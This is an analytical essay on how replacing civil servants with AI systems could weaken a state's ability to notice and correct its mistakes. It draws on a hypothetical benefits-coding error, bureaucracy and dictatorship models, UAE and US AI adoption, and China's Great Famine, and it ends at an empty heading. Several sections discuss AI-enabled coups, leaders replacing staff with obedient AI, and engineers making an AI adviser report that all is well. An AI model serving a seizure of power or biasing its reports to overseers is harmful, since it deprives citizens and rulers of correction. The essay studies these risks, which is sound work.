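# Loss of Error Correction When Automated Administration Replaces Officials

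## What officials do besides carrying out orders

A civil service is the permanent staff through which a government collects taxes, pays benefits, issues permits and enforces its laws. Its formal job is to carry out the decisions of whoever governs. Though few job descriptions mention it, civil servants also see how a policy affects people, tell their superiors when it goes wrong, and occasionally refuse to continue it. Software can already do much of the formal job. But if a ruler who had seized power replaced the whole civil service with AI systems, he might have no one to tell him that a policy was failing.

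Automated administration is government in which software, including AI systems, decides individual cases and compiles the reports that leaders read. No state runs without officials, so nobody can directly observe what happens when software replaces them all. The evidence has to come from past dictatorships, automated schemes that failed inside ordinary governments, and tests of current AI models, each of which only partly resembles a state without officials.

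Error correction is the process by which a state puts a mistake right, and it has five steps. Someone notices that something is wrong and reports it to somebody with the power to act. The recipient has to believe the report. Someone then has to decide to change course, which may be expensive or embarrassing. Finally, the state repairs both the faulty policy and the damage it has already done. A failure at any step leaves the mistake in place. For example, a ministry with excellent complaints data will not correct its mistakes if the minister thinks that complainers are liars.

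Officials help correct errors in three ways. They see cases at first hand, they pass reports upward, and they can refuse or delay a bad order, which limits the harm while the report is on its way. Reporting and refusing are both risky for the official. Independent officials, meaning public employees whom the ruler is not free to dismiss or punish for an unwelcome report or refusal, face less of that risk.

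### One coding mistake, with officials and without

A hypothetical country pays families a monthly allowance for each child up to the age of 18, or up to 20 if the child is still at school. The allowance for these older pupils goes to 200,000 families. A programmer writes new payment software that stops the allowance at 18 unless the national school register shows that the child is enrolled. The software mistakenly treats a blank entry as meaning that the child is not enrolled. Schools in the mountain districts send in their registers on paper, and the entries reach the database months late, so 6,000 pupils who are still attending school have blank entries.

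A mother brings a clerk in one district office a letter from the headmaster. By Thursday the clerk has seen four such letters, and she knows the school because her nephew goes there. She tells her supervisor, who rings two neighbouring offices, hears the same story and writes to the ministry. The ministry may not believe him at first, because its figures show spending on the allowance falling, which looks like the saving the minister promised. An official there telephones six schools, and then someone has to take the matter to the minister, who decides whether to admit the mistake and find the money. The repair takes time, as programmers correct the rule and staff in every mountain district trace the families and pay the arrears. Meanwhile, the clerk has disobeyed her instructions and used a tray for missing documents to hold the files of the families she met, so their payments have continued.

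This version can fail if the clerk doesn't care, the supervisor is afraid, or the minister prefers the saving. Officials have also used that tray to block reforms that deserved to succeed.

The clerk found a rule error, a fault in the rule or model itself, which repeats in every case it touches. A case error is a wrong decision in one case under a sound rule, as when a typist enters a birth year of 2006 instead of 2009 and a family with a 17-year-old loses its allowance. Offices full of people make case errors all the time. If typists make a mistake in one file in a hundred, 2,000 of the 200,000 families get a wrong decision, but the mistakes are unrelated, and each family can correct its own by showing a birth certificate. Well-made software makes few case errors, but its rule errors affect everyone to whom the rule applies. If a fault affects *n* families and lasts *t* months, they lose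 *n* × *t* monthly payments in total, which in the example is 6,000 for every month of delay. If clerks quietly hold back a share *h* of the stoppages, the loss falls to *n* × *t* × (1 − *h*). Officials can therefore reduce the damage from a rule error by reporting it, which shortens *t*, and by disobeying, which raises *h*.

The two kinds of error also need different checks. An auditor who samples 500 files and checks whether each decision followed the rule will find the mistyped birth years but pass every mountain file, because the software applied the rule as the programmer wrote it. To catch the rule error, someone has to compare the decision with the ground truth, which is the real state of the case as established by a source other than the system being examined. Here, that means finding out whether the child was at school.

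If software replaces the officials, the mother has no counter to go to. She photographs the headmaster's letter and submits it through an app, where a second program handles appeals. If its designers made it check every claim against the school register, it finds the same blank and turns her down. If they let it weigh documents, it may well accept the letter and restore her payment. The other families must then appeal one by one, unless the designers also thought to make it look for a pattern among the letters.

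A monitoring program could flag a jump in stoppages in the mountain districts within a day, long before any supervisor had phoned his neighbours. But someone must have requested that program, chosen what it measures and left it running. Another program then summarises its warning for the ruler. If he doubts the summary, he has no official who can telephone six schools, and can only consult more software, which may draw on the same register. The decision is his alone. Meanwhile, with no tray to hold them up, all 6,000 stoppages take effect on the first night.

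The automated state has a clear advantage at the last step. One corrected line of code takes effect in every district at once, and the state can pay the arrears the same evening. Some people expect AI to administer better than humans overall, and they have a good case when it comes to repairing known mistakes. The automated state has more difficulty with the four earlier steps. Officials do not guarantee those steps either. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an automated calculation to raise false debts against welfare recipients, ran for more than four years in a government staffed by civil servants.

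### The ruler who needs no staff

The idea that a ruler might do without staff altogether comes from work on coups. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, begins its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by observing that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this dependence spreads power through a society. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would end it, because a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to him alone. He could continue to do this after taking power, and discard even the allies who had helped him.

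Civil servants have some discretion in how they carry out an order, and they can refuse it or expose it if they think it illegitimate. Forethought is concerned that a head of state who replaces them with loyal software escapes that check, and it worries most about replacements in bodies that exist to restrain the head of state, such as electoral commissions. In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems into the whole executive branch, with instructions to put his directives first and with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

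The argument applies only if AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as public administration and strategy, and governments put such systems into key institutions. In April 2025, Forethought placed AI of this kind well beyond the systems of the day, though plausibly only five or ten years off. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default. It foresees pressure for systems that obey the law, and it recommends training them to refuse illegal orders. An AI official of that kind would keep part of the human official's power to say no. It is doubtful that a ruler who had already seized power would tolerate such an official, although Forethought thinks that no single leader could easily remove some of the safeguards, such as terms of service that the supplier enforces by technical means.

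Forethought treats staff almost entirely as a check on power and says little about what a ruler learns from them. It comes closest in a scenario where military officers all rely on one AI adviser, and plotters use it to tell every officer at once that a coup has already succeeded. The officers are misled in that scenario, but replacing officials also creates a separate danger, that the leader himself becomes ignorant. The clerk who held back the files also counted the letters, so a ruler who dismisses her because she might disobey loses an informant as well. He may not miss her, because the reports he stops receiving are ones he would not have welcomed.

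Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* when the US Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, reportedly wanted to replace federal workers with machines. They point out that a president's orders often have no real effect until they change what public servants do, and that the number and continuity of those servants make change harder. Written law always leaves room for judgment, and in a human bureaucracy many people exercise that judgment. If AI replaced them, changing one prompt could make a welfare programme favour one group over another.

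Schneier and Sanders grant that this could help a newly elected government quickly do what its voters asked for. Officials slow good orders as well as bad ones. But they also slow mistaken orders, which matter most for error correction. When an order has to pass through thousands of officials, a few of them will probably see what is wrong with it. A prompt containing a mistake takes effect everywhere at once, exactly as the intended version would have.

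### How far governments had automated by late 2026

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious national plan, and it keeps officials in place. In April 2026 the government announced that within two years it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, also expected AI to evaluate results and make improvements in real time, which leaves open whether the same systems would both run a service and evaluate it. The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new methods, which gives ministers some reason not to be the first to report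 problems.

The government's first products were four agents, launched in May, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* presents them mostly as help for existing teams. The customer service agent, for example, quickly finds information for the human who is answering. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, the Cabinet approved a programme in the same month to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new joiners, and each ministry was to form a project team headed by its minister. By August the project had extended to strategy and policy work. More than 100 federal officials attended the opening workshop, and the news agency ANI, in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026),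 reported its motto as "Human leads, AI enables".

In September the Cabinet made a decision that more directly affects what leaders read. It adopted an AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised systems that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before ministers and recommend what to do. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources". Restricting the sources is reasonable because it keeps out rumour and forged documents. But it also means that a clerk's story about four letters, which could reach a human briefing by accident, can reach the AI Advisor only if somebody has approved the channel that carries it.

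In late November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI. *UAE's next AI leap*, by Dhanusha Gokulan of Gulf News, lists targets that include cutting the time government operations take by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. Accuracy is harder to measure from inside a system than time, because somebody has to establish the ground truth first.

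In the United States automation is broader and less centralised. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports official figures, published in April 2026, in which 56 federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier. About half, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment. Common uses include summarising text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told the news site FedScoop that the increase probably reflected both new uses and fuller reporting, and also pointed to NASA, which had raised its own count to 425.

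Neither country comes close to the scenario of a ruler without staff, and neither programme follows a seizure of power. But keeping officials in post does not by itself preserve their work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that states use for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, one each in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found that weak compliance by users was one of the features that enabled abuse, and that it could reduce human oversight to a formality. The paper relies on public records of secretive systems, and the six were chosen partly because such records existed, so the comparison cannot show how common the problem is across government.

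## How reports are distorted on the way up a hierarchy

A report from a local office usually passes through several people before it reaches anyone who can change the policy. In the school allowance example, at least three people stood between the mothers and the minister, and each decided what to pass on and how to put it. People lose part of a message by repeating and shortening it, even when they mean well. They also change it on purpose when the truth could harm them.

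### Loss through relaying

The economist Gordon Tullock, who had worked for nine years in the US Foreign Service, called the first problem "whispering down the lane", after the children's game. He wrote in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and also grows with the complexity of the message, in a passage quoted in Econlib's guide to his work.

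Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) used the same idea to explain why firms cannot grow without limit. It drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or a drawing along a line, as *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts. Eighteen people in turn copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous copy, and the last drawing was a recognisable cat. Bartlett noted that his participants were often well satisfied with their efforts and believed they had left out only unimportant details.

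These losses compound. If officials at each of *n* levels pass on a share *f* of the bad news they receive, the share that reaches the top is *f*ⁿ. With six levels, 53 per cent of the bad news reaches the top if *f* = 0.9, but only 26 per cent if *f* = 0.8. A hierarchy can therefore lose most of its bad news without any one official being very dishonest.

Williamson applied this to orders going down as well as reports coming up, and he thought the loss would occur even if everybody wanted the same thing. One response is to have fewer levels. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five. But a manager with ten subordinates has less time to listen to each, so *f* may fall as *n* does.

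The formula assumes that information lost at one level is never recovered. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disputed this in 1980. They argued that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the chain, and that with effective monitoring an organisation could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both claims. They say errors don't grow in simple proportion, because each level can distort only the part of the message that has reached it intact. They also say an organisation can't grow indefinitely without loss, because monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than its original. They are right about a single chain, but a superior who can compare the copy with the original no longer depends on the chain alone.

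The formula also treats all news alike, though some kinds are probably passed on more accurately than others. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* used questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of supervising people. Supervision by measured output carried through three levels with relatively little loss, while supervision by watching behavior showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The study was about supervision, not bad news, but it suggests that figures survive relaying better than impressions do. The clerk's count of four letters might well reach the minister, but the clerk's sense that the mothers were telling the truth probably would not.

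Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a minister cannot read everything that thousands of officials write. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs considered officials who each condense a message before passing it on. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) quotes him as saying that the final version will be "very different in quality from the original input". Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* notes that a bureaucracy gathers far more information than one person could. So even a minister who hears half of what his officials notice is better informed than he would be without them.

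Downs had summarised his theory earlier, in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), where he expected the picture at the top to be too optimistic and too close to what the leaders already believed. He also wrote that leaders need to bypass intermediate levels and keep more than one channel open to check their official channels, although both remedies look wasteful. If each level passes on 80 per cent of bad news, skipping three levels out of six raises the share that arrives from 26 to 51 per cent. Adding a second chain of six levels instead gives each piece of bad news a 46 per cent chance of arriving by at least one route, provided the two chains fail independently. But a second agency is also a hierarchy, with its own distortions. Downs proposed as a law that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another.

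A superior who knows his subordinates' habits can also correct for them. If a minister has learnt that his offices report a quarter of the complaints they receive, he can multiply their figure by four. This works for quantities, as long as the bias stays the same and the offices don't notice the correction and adjust their figures. It doesn't help with a problem that nobody has reported, because there is no figure to correct.

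### Telling superiors what they want to hear

Unlike Bartlett's participants, officials often have a reason to prefer one message to another. Tullock pointed out that a government office sells nothing, so its managers have no profit figure to judge their staff by. They use things like seniority, popularity and flattery instead, so staff get ahead by agreeing with the boss.

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993) that this can happen even if the boss isn't vain. In his model, a manager asks a worker to find something out but can't directly measure how well she does it. He has his own opinion, based on imperfect information, and he rewards her for agreeing with it because agreement is some evidence that she did the work. The worker has some idea of what he thinks, so she shades her answer towards it. If she finds that 6,000 pupils have lost their allowance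 and believes he expects 1,000, she reports a number in between. The larger the reward, the more she shades her answer. An employer therefore has to give up some honesty to get more effort, and may do better to weaken the incentive where honest reports matter most.

This is an unexpected point in favour of officials being almost impossible to fire or demote, which Tullock complained about. An official on a fixed salary in a secure post may be lazy, but she has less reason to guess what the minister wants to hear.

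Under a dictator, the penalty for unwelcome news can be much worse than a missed bonus, and the more people fear a ruler, the less truth they tell him. In his 1998 book on the political economy of dictatorship, quoted in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024), Ronald Wintrobe argued that a ruler who threatens his subjects knows less about what they really think, and so has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The 2024 paper illustrates it with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who addressed a crowd from a balcony in Bucharest in December 1989. Party officials had assembled the crowd for him, but it jeered. Film of the event records his shock, and he was dead within four days.

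The distortion may also worsen over time. *The Dictator Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2023) models a ruler who governs using only what his advisers tell him. Their deception responds to the country's difficulties and never decreases. In the model, the ruler keeps effective control for some months, perhaps a year. The country then deteriorates over many years, while he continues to believe that the government is doing a reasonable though imperfect job. Putkaradze matched the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. One historical series is weak evidence, and much of the result follows from the assumption that deception never decreases. That assumption is plausible, though, because an adviser who starts telling the truth has to explain his earlier reports.

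### Why a fearful ruler picks weaker advisers

Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, describe two broad options for a ruler choosing where to get his information. He can allow free media and open discussion, but then citizens learn what he learns, including how many of their neighbours are unhappy. Or he can rely on secret services and digital surveillance, but a ruler who depends on secret services in effect has to share power with them.

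A ruler also chooses his advisers, and *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models the trade-off he faces between loyalty and competence. In each period the ruler may be vulnerable to a challenger, but he can't tell whether he is. A safe policy protects him but leaves him worse off if there was no danger, so he wants to use it only when he is vulnerable. He appoints an adviser, who receives a warning signal, and a more competent adviser receives a more accurate one. An adviser who sees danger can report it and keep his wage, or he can tell the ruler that all is well and collect a reward from the opposition if the ruler falls. If the ruler survives, he discovers the lie and punishes the adviser.

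A competent adviser is more dangerous to a ruler than a less competent one because he can better tell when betrayal would succeed. Suppose that the ruler is vulnerable one time in five. An adviser whose signal is right 95 per cent of the time can be 83 per cent sure that the ruler is vulnerable when the signal shows it. If his signal is right only 60 per cent of the time, he can be just 27 per cent sure. If the punishment for a failed betrayal hurts as much as the wage pleases, the first adviser will betray the ruler for any reward above about 1.4 times his wage, while the second will require more than about 6.3 times.

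How much a ruler values loyalty over competence depends on what he would lose with his office. Killing a defeated rival makes another challenge less likely in the near term, but it gives the ruler a reputation, and whoever overthrows him later will think him too dangerous to leave alive. With more at stake, he chooses a more loyal and less competent adviser and makes more mistakes. Repression and bad decisions therefore reinforce each other, and a ruler who behaves rationally at every step can still end up surrounded by people who know very little. Egorov and Sonin think this explains decisions like the invasion of Ukraine, where the advisers stayed loyal but failed to warn the ruler of the likely disaster.

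They describe the evidence on that decision as anecdotal. The evidence from China is more systematic. Their 2024 survey cites Bai and Zhou, who found that the Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. It also cites Mattingly's analysis of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army, in which loyal officers gained ground over officers with combat experience when the regime's worries shifted from foreign to domestic threats. The trade-off between loyalty and competence is not inevitable, however. According to Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, the Communist Party after Mao avoided it by rotating and promoting officials within the party, although other researchers have found that nepotism still matters a lot at the very top.

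### When ignorance endangers the ruler

Wintrobe's argument is incomplete, because a repressive ruler has more force as well as less information. Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to determine which effect is stronger. In the model, a ruler and an opposition compete for power, which is worth 1 to whichever side holds it. Neither side knows whether the ruler is popular, but both believe he is with probability *p*.

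The model begins with a public sign of the ruler's standing, such as the mood of a crowd. A popular ruler always receives a show of support. Because frightened people pretend, an unpopular ruler also receives one with probability *q*, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising always saves him but has a cost, which is lower in a more repressive state because the forces are already on the payroll. The opposition sees both the public sign and the ruler's choice, then decides whether to challenge him at a cost *k*. It wins only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

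If the crowd jeers, everybody knows that the ruler is unpopular, and he mobilises. Cheering is harder to interpret. The probability that he really is popular is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*),

which falls as *q* rises. The opposition stays at home if the probability that he is unpopular is no greater than *k*. If it is greater, the ruler has to choose between paying for a mobilisation that may be unnecessary and risking a challenge that may succeed. Gehlbach and colleagues use the term "dictator's dilemma" for this choice. He mobilises if what he keeps after paying the cost is more than his chance of being popular.

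The table works through three regimes with invented numbers, taking *p* as 0.4 and *k* as 0.3.

| Regime | Chance that an unpopular ruler is cheered (*q*) | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising | What happens after cheering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly repressive | 0.2 | 77% | 0.8 | Nobody challenges him and he needs no troops |
| Moderately repressive | 0.5 | 57% | 0.5 | He gambles on the cheering and the opposition challenges him |
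| Very repressive | 0.9 | 43% | 0.2 | He mobilises, perhaps for nothing |

The dilemma arises only in the last two rows. Mild repression is not always best for the ruler, because under it an unpopular ruler usually faces open discontent and must then mobilise, which is a heavy burden. The middle row exists only if the ruler was fairly unlikely to be popular in the first place. Gehlbach and colleagues place Ceauşescu in this row because he took the public displays at face value and lost power.

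The opposition's doubts matter as much as the ruler's own. A ruler would be safe if he could convince his opponents that the cheering was sincere. A partly rigged election can convince them, as long as he sometimes loses when he is unpopular, since nobody would believe a result that was certain in advance. With the numbers in the middle row, the best such election raises his chance of surviving without troops from 57 to 82 per cent. The journal version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), stresses that using such elections can lead a ruler to choose more repression. Fear makes the cheering less convincing to his opponents, but an election win can still persuade them not to challenge him. Elections increase repression in this way only when a repressive apparatus is neither too easy nor too hard to build. When it is easy to build, elections can replace some of the repression.

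A formal replication, *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, confirmed all the proofs but pointed to an important simplification, which is that a single number, repressiveness, sets both how much people pretend and how easily the ruler can use force. In a real state these could change separately. The main model also gives the ruler no private intelligence, though an online appendix adds some. It deals only with the ruler's popularity, so a ruler could be perfectly secure in all three rows and still not know that 6,000 pupils had lost their allowance.

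### What changes when software carries the reports

None of these models includes software, so applying them to automated administration means changing their assumptions. The loss from relaying changes most clearly, because a program can copy a district's records to the capital without altering them, and the ruler can open any file himself, bypassing every level. If one level that passes on 90 per cent of the bad news replaced six such levels, the share that arrives would rise from 53 to 90 per cent. The records still have to be condensed, because no ruler can read 200,000 files, and a program that summarises them may leave out what matters, just as an official might.

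An AI adviser might also make it easier for a ruler to choose between loyalty and competence. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a competent adviser is a threat because the opposition can reward him. An AI has no wage and no career to pursue under the next regime, so a ruler who trusted it could choose the most accurate one available, provided its reports weren't biased toward what he wanted to hear. But the engineers who build and maintain it do have careers, and they could make it report that all is well, so a fearful ruler might start choosing engineers for their loyalty.

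Automated force, however, would remove one of the few selfish reasons a dictator has for wanting honest reports about his subjects. If software made mobilising almost free, the ruler in the Gehlbach model would mobilise whenever he had any doubt, and he would survive whether or not people hated him. He would no longer face the dilemma, but only because he would no longer need to know whether they did.

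Even a ruler who wants the truth receives only what the system was built to record. If it records a share *c* of the bad news, the share that reaches him is *c* × *f*ⁿ, and perfect copying cannot raise this above *c*. A system that copies perfectly but has fields for only half of what goes wrong delivers 50 per cent, slightly less than the 53 per cent that six levels of moderately candid officials would deliver if those at the bottom noticed everything. Real officials miss a great deal, so the system could easily deliver more than they do. The result depends on how often the designers made a field for the important fact. In the allowance example, they made a field for enrolment but none for a late register, so the software could not record why the entry was blank.

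People also still decide what goes into the fields. A headmaster whose school's budget depends on the number of pupils has a reason to enter too many in the register. The false harvest figures in China's Great Famine began with local officials, and a database would have carried those figures to Beijing faster. Citizens who fear the ruler are careful about what they type into an app, which affects any model later trained on their answers. Removing the middle of the hierarchy prevents officials there from distorting reports, but it also removes people who might question a false one, like the supervisor who rang two neighbouring offices before he wrote to the ministry.

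## China's Great Famine: false reports and quotas that could not adjust

Between 1959 and 1961 China suffered the deadliest famine in history. Estimates range from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths, most of them in the countryside. *Grain, Local Politics, and the Making of Mao's Famine in Wuwei, 1958–1961* (Cao and Yang, 2015) reports that about 245,000 people died in Wuwei county alone, a quarter of its population. China had officials at every level from the village to the capital, but for two years they kept collecting grain from places where people were starving.

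The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid industrialisation that Mao Zedong began in 1958. About 41 million people left farm work between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel, and those who stayed on the new collective farms had little reason to work hard. The state controlled all trade in grain. Under a system known as procurement, it told each province how much grain to hand over, and used it to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. The harvest fell by 15 per cent in 1959, yet the state took more grain than the year before.

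Economists disagree about which step of error correction failed. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, preliminary draft) attributes the failure to false reports, which kept the central government from learning of the famine. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) attributes it to procurement quotas that the government fixed in advance and could not easily change when the harvest failed.

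### What officials told Beijing

In June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan province announced a wheat harvest equal to about 15 tons per hectare. Others soon claimed more, and by September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tons of rice per hectare. All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' table overstated their total output for 1958. Jilin overstated its output the least, by 13.4 per cent. Shandong overstated its output by 307.8 per cent, reporting 50 million tons when it had grown about 12 million.

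Local officials were behaving like Prendergast's yes men. The central government knew they were exaggerating and tried to allow for it, but badly underestimated how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, made a national grain estimate of 425 million tons, which he thought was cautious, and assured Mao of at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. Fan and colleagues suspect that Mao's own hopes for the campaign kept him from discounting the reports enough.

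The government then acted as if it had grain to spare. Mao proposed sowing less land, and the area under grain fell by about 10 per cent in 1959. China's net grain exports that year were 4.16 million tons, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. The economists Kasahara and Li estimate that grain exports explain 12 per cent of the excess deaths, a fifth of the effect of higher procurement rates. The exports were a fairly small cause of the famine, but they are good evidence that the government believed the harvest was large.

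Beijing had few ways to check the reports. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage. Newspapers printed the claims of record harvests, and China lacked the free press that Amartya Sen credits with preventing famines. Local governments controlled the statistical offices. Xue Muqiao, the director of the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

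### Working out who knew

No record shows exactly what Mao or the provincial officials knew about the famine, so Fan and colleagues inferred it from how each handled grain. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send away. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining procured grain to sell back to villages that were short of food. They could also draw on local granaries without telling Beijing. Provincial officials who knew about the famine would be expected to sell back more grain where it was worse, and Beijing, if it knew, would be expected to take less from the harder-hit provinces.

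Fan and colleagues compared provinces from 1954 to 1966, measuring the famine by the fall in the harvest, two estimates of excess deaths, and the number of people born in each year who survived to a later census. In 1954, when rivers flooded, Beijing took about 0.28 tons less grain from a province for every ton of lost harvest. In 1959 it made no such cut, and by most of the measures it took more from the provinces that were suffering most. It began to take significantly less from them only in 1961. Provincial officials, however, were already selling back about 0.15 tons more for every ton of lost harvest in 1959, which was far too little but shows that they knew about the shortages.

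It is harder to show that Beijing did not know about the famine. The test assumes that Beijing would have acted if it had known. Fan and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that peasants were the Communist Party's main supporters and that Mao eventually reversed his policies. But the figures would look much the same if Mao had known earlier and refused to act.

Archives show that Beijing received warnings. In April 1958 the Central Committee's office circulated a summary reporting acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions, according to *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013), a review of a collection of party documents. In the spring of 1959 Mao worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. That July, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the campaign and the false reports, and Mao purged him.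 In *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Bernstein argued that Mao already understood how political pressure on officials had led to deaths, and wilfully ignored the lesson after Lushan. The historian Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, also finds that the failure of the Great Leap Forward was quickly evident and that people purposefully ignored it.

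These documents rule out complete ignorance on the government's part. Fan and colleagues' results fit better with a government that knew people were hungry but not how many or where, and that had made it dangerous to report hunger. A few local officials did report shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they reported that the problem was under control, although it had become worse. Other officials stopped letters to higher authorities. One county party secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters, including one in which a propaganda official told Mao about the exaggeration and the starvation. The writer was sentenced to hard labour.

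Mao learned the scale of the famine only in October 1960, from a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about a million people had died. He sent senior colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. Early in 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the party, spent two months in his home province of Hunan and learned how false the harvest figures were. China imported 5.8 million tons of grain that year, up from almost none in 1960, and excess deaths fell from about 10 million to 2 million.

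### Quotas based on old harvests

Meng and colleagues start from a different puzzle: people starved even though the countryside as a whole seems to have had enough food. After procurement in 1959, rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day, almost three times the 804 that the researchers consider necessary to prevent high mortality. Mass starvation was possible only if some places had much less food than others.

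The "almost three times" figure depends on a very low threshold and counts all the grain left in the villages, although farmers needed some of it for seed and animals. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) uses county records and finds that the average amount left during the famine fell below 165 kilograms per person a year, compared with Meng and colleagues' 237 kilograms for 1959. But 165 kilograms still provides about 1,620 calories a day, so distribution probably mattered a great deal even if the margin was smaller than Meng and colleagues suggest.

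Death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person, but only during the famine. Since the official harvest figures might still be inflated, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population. They found the same pattern across 511 counties when they measured the famine's severity by the number of survivors born in each year.

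They explain it by the way the government set quotas. It took a larger share from productive regions, and because officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, it based each quota on old figures. Meng and colleagues approximate the government's forecast as

expected output = *P* × (1 + *g*)²,

where *P* is output per person two years earlier and *g* is the average growth rate over the three years up to then. Suppose that a province grew 300 kilograms per person two years ago and that its output had been rising by 4 per cent a year. The government expects 324 kilograms. If output rose to 312 last year and then fell by 15 per cent, the real harvest is 265, and the quota takes no account of the missing 59 kilograms.

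In data from 1954 to 1964, death rates rose with this gap when the harvest fell well short of the forecast. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths to the mechanism, depending on what else they control for. The estimate combines the harm from taking too much grain and from sending relief too late, because the data cannot separate them.

Fixed quotas also had the advantage of giving local leaders less reason to lie about their harvests. Leaders had often under-reported to keep more grain, but a fixed quota didn't depend on that year's report.

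### Two regions and a city

Meng and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. Region A grows 250 tons in a normal year and region B grows 170. One year in five, both lose a fifth of their harvest, leaving A with 200 tons and B with 136. The government wants everyone to have the same amount on average, so every year it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B for the city. In a normal year nobody goes short. In a bad year A keeps 94 tons, which is less than it needs and less than B keeps, although A grew far more.

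The first row of the table gives their result for a bad year. The other rows change the quotas or the reports.

| Quotas | Reports | Left in A | Left in B | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Accurate past harvests | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Fixed in advance | A exaggerated its past harvests by 10% | 78 | 115 | 142 |
| Adjusted after the harvest | Both regions report a normal harvest | 90 | 106 | 140 |
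| Adjusted after the harvest | Accurate | 112 | 112 | 112 |

Everybody has enough only in the last row, where reports are honest and the quota is flexible. With a fixed quota, region A still goes short even if its officials report honestly. If they hide the bad harvest, a flexible quota leaves the region slightly worse off than a fixed one. Meng and colleagues accept that exaggeration and inflexible quotas made each other worse, but they argue that a flexible system would have avoided taking too much grain. That is true only if the government had learned the real size of the harvest.

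Fan and colleagues doubt that the quotas were so rigid. After the floods of 1954, the government cut the amount it took from Hubei province from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent grain in. Meng and colleagues reply in effect that such relief was not in proportion to the losses. Fan and colleagues also report that from 1955 to 1957 the government fixed quotas for three years at a time, but in 1958 it began to base them on estimates of the coming harvest. False reports could then raise the quotas directly, just as officials were competing to exaggerate.

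Some of the false figures came from the central government, which assigned unrealistic yield targets to most counties from 1958. Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, found that higher targets led officials to take too much grain. A target one standard deviation higher raised a county's death rate in 1960 by 18 per thousand.

The evidence therefore best supports a combination of the two explanations. Officials had led Beijing to expect large harvests, and the procurement system based its quotas on those expectations and did not lower the quotas when the harvest fell.

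### What software could have changed

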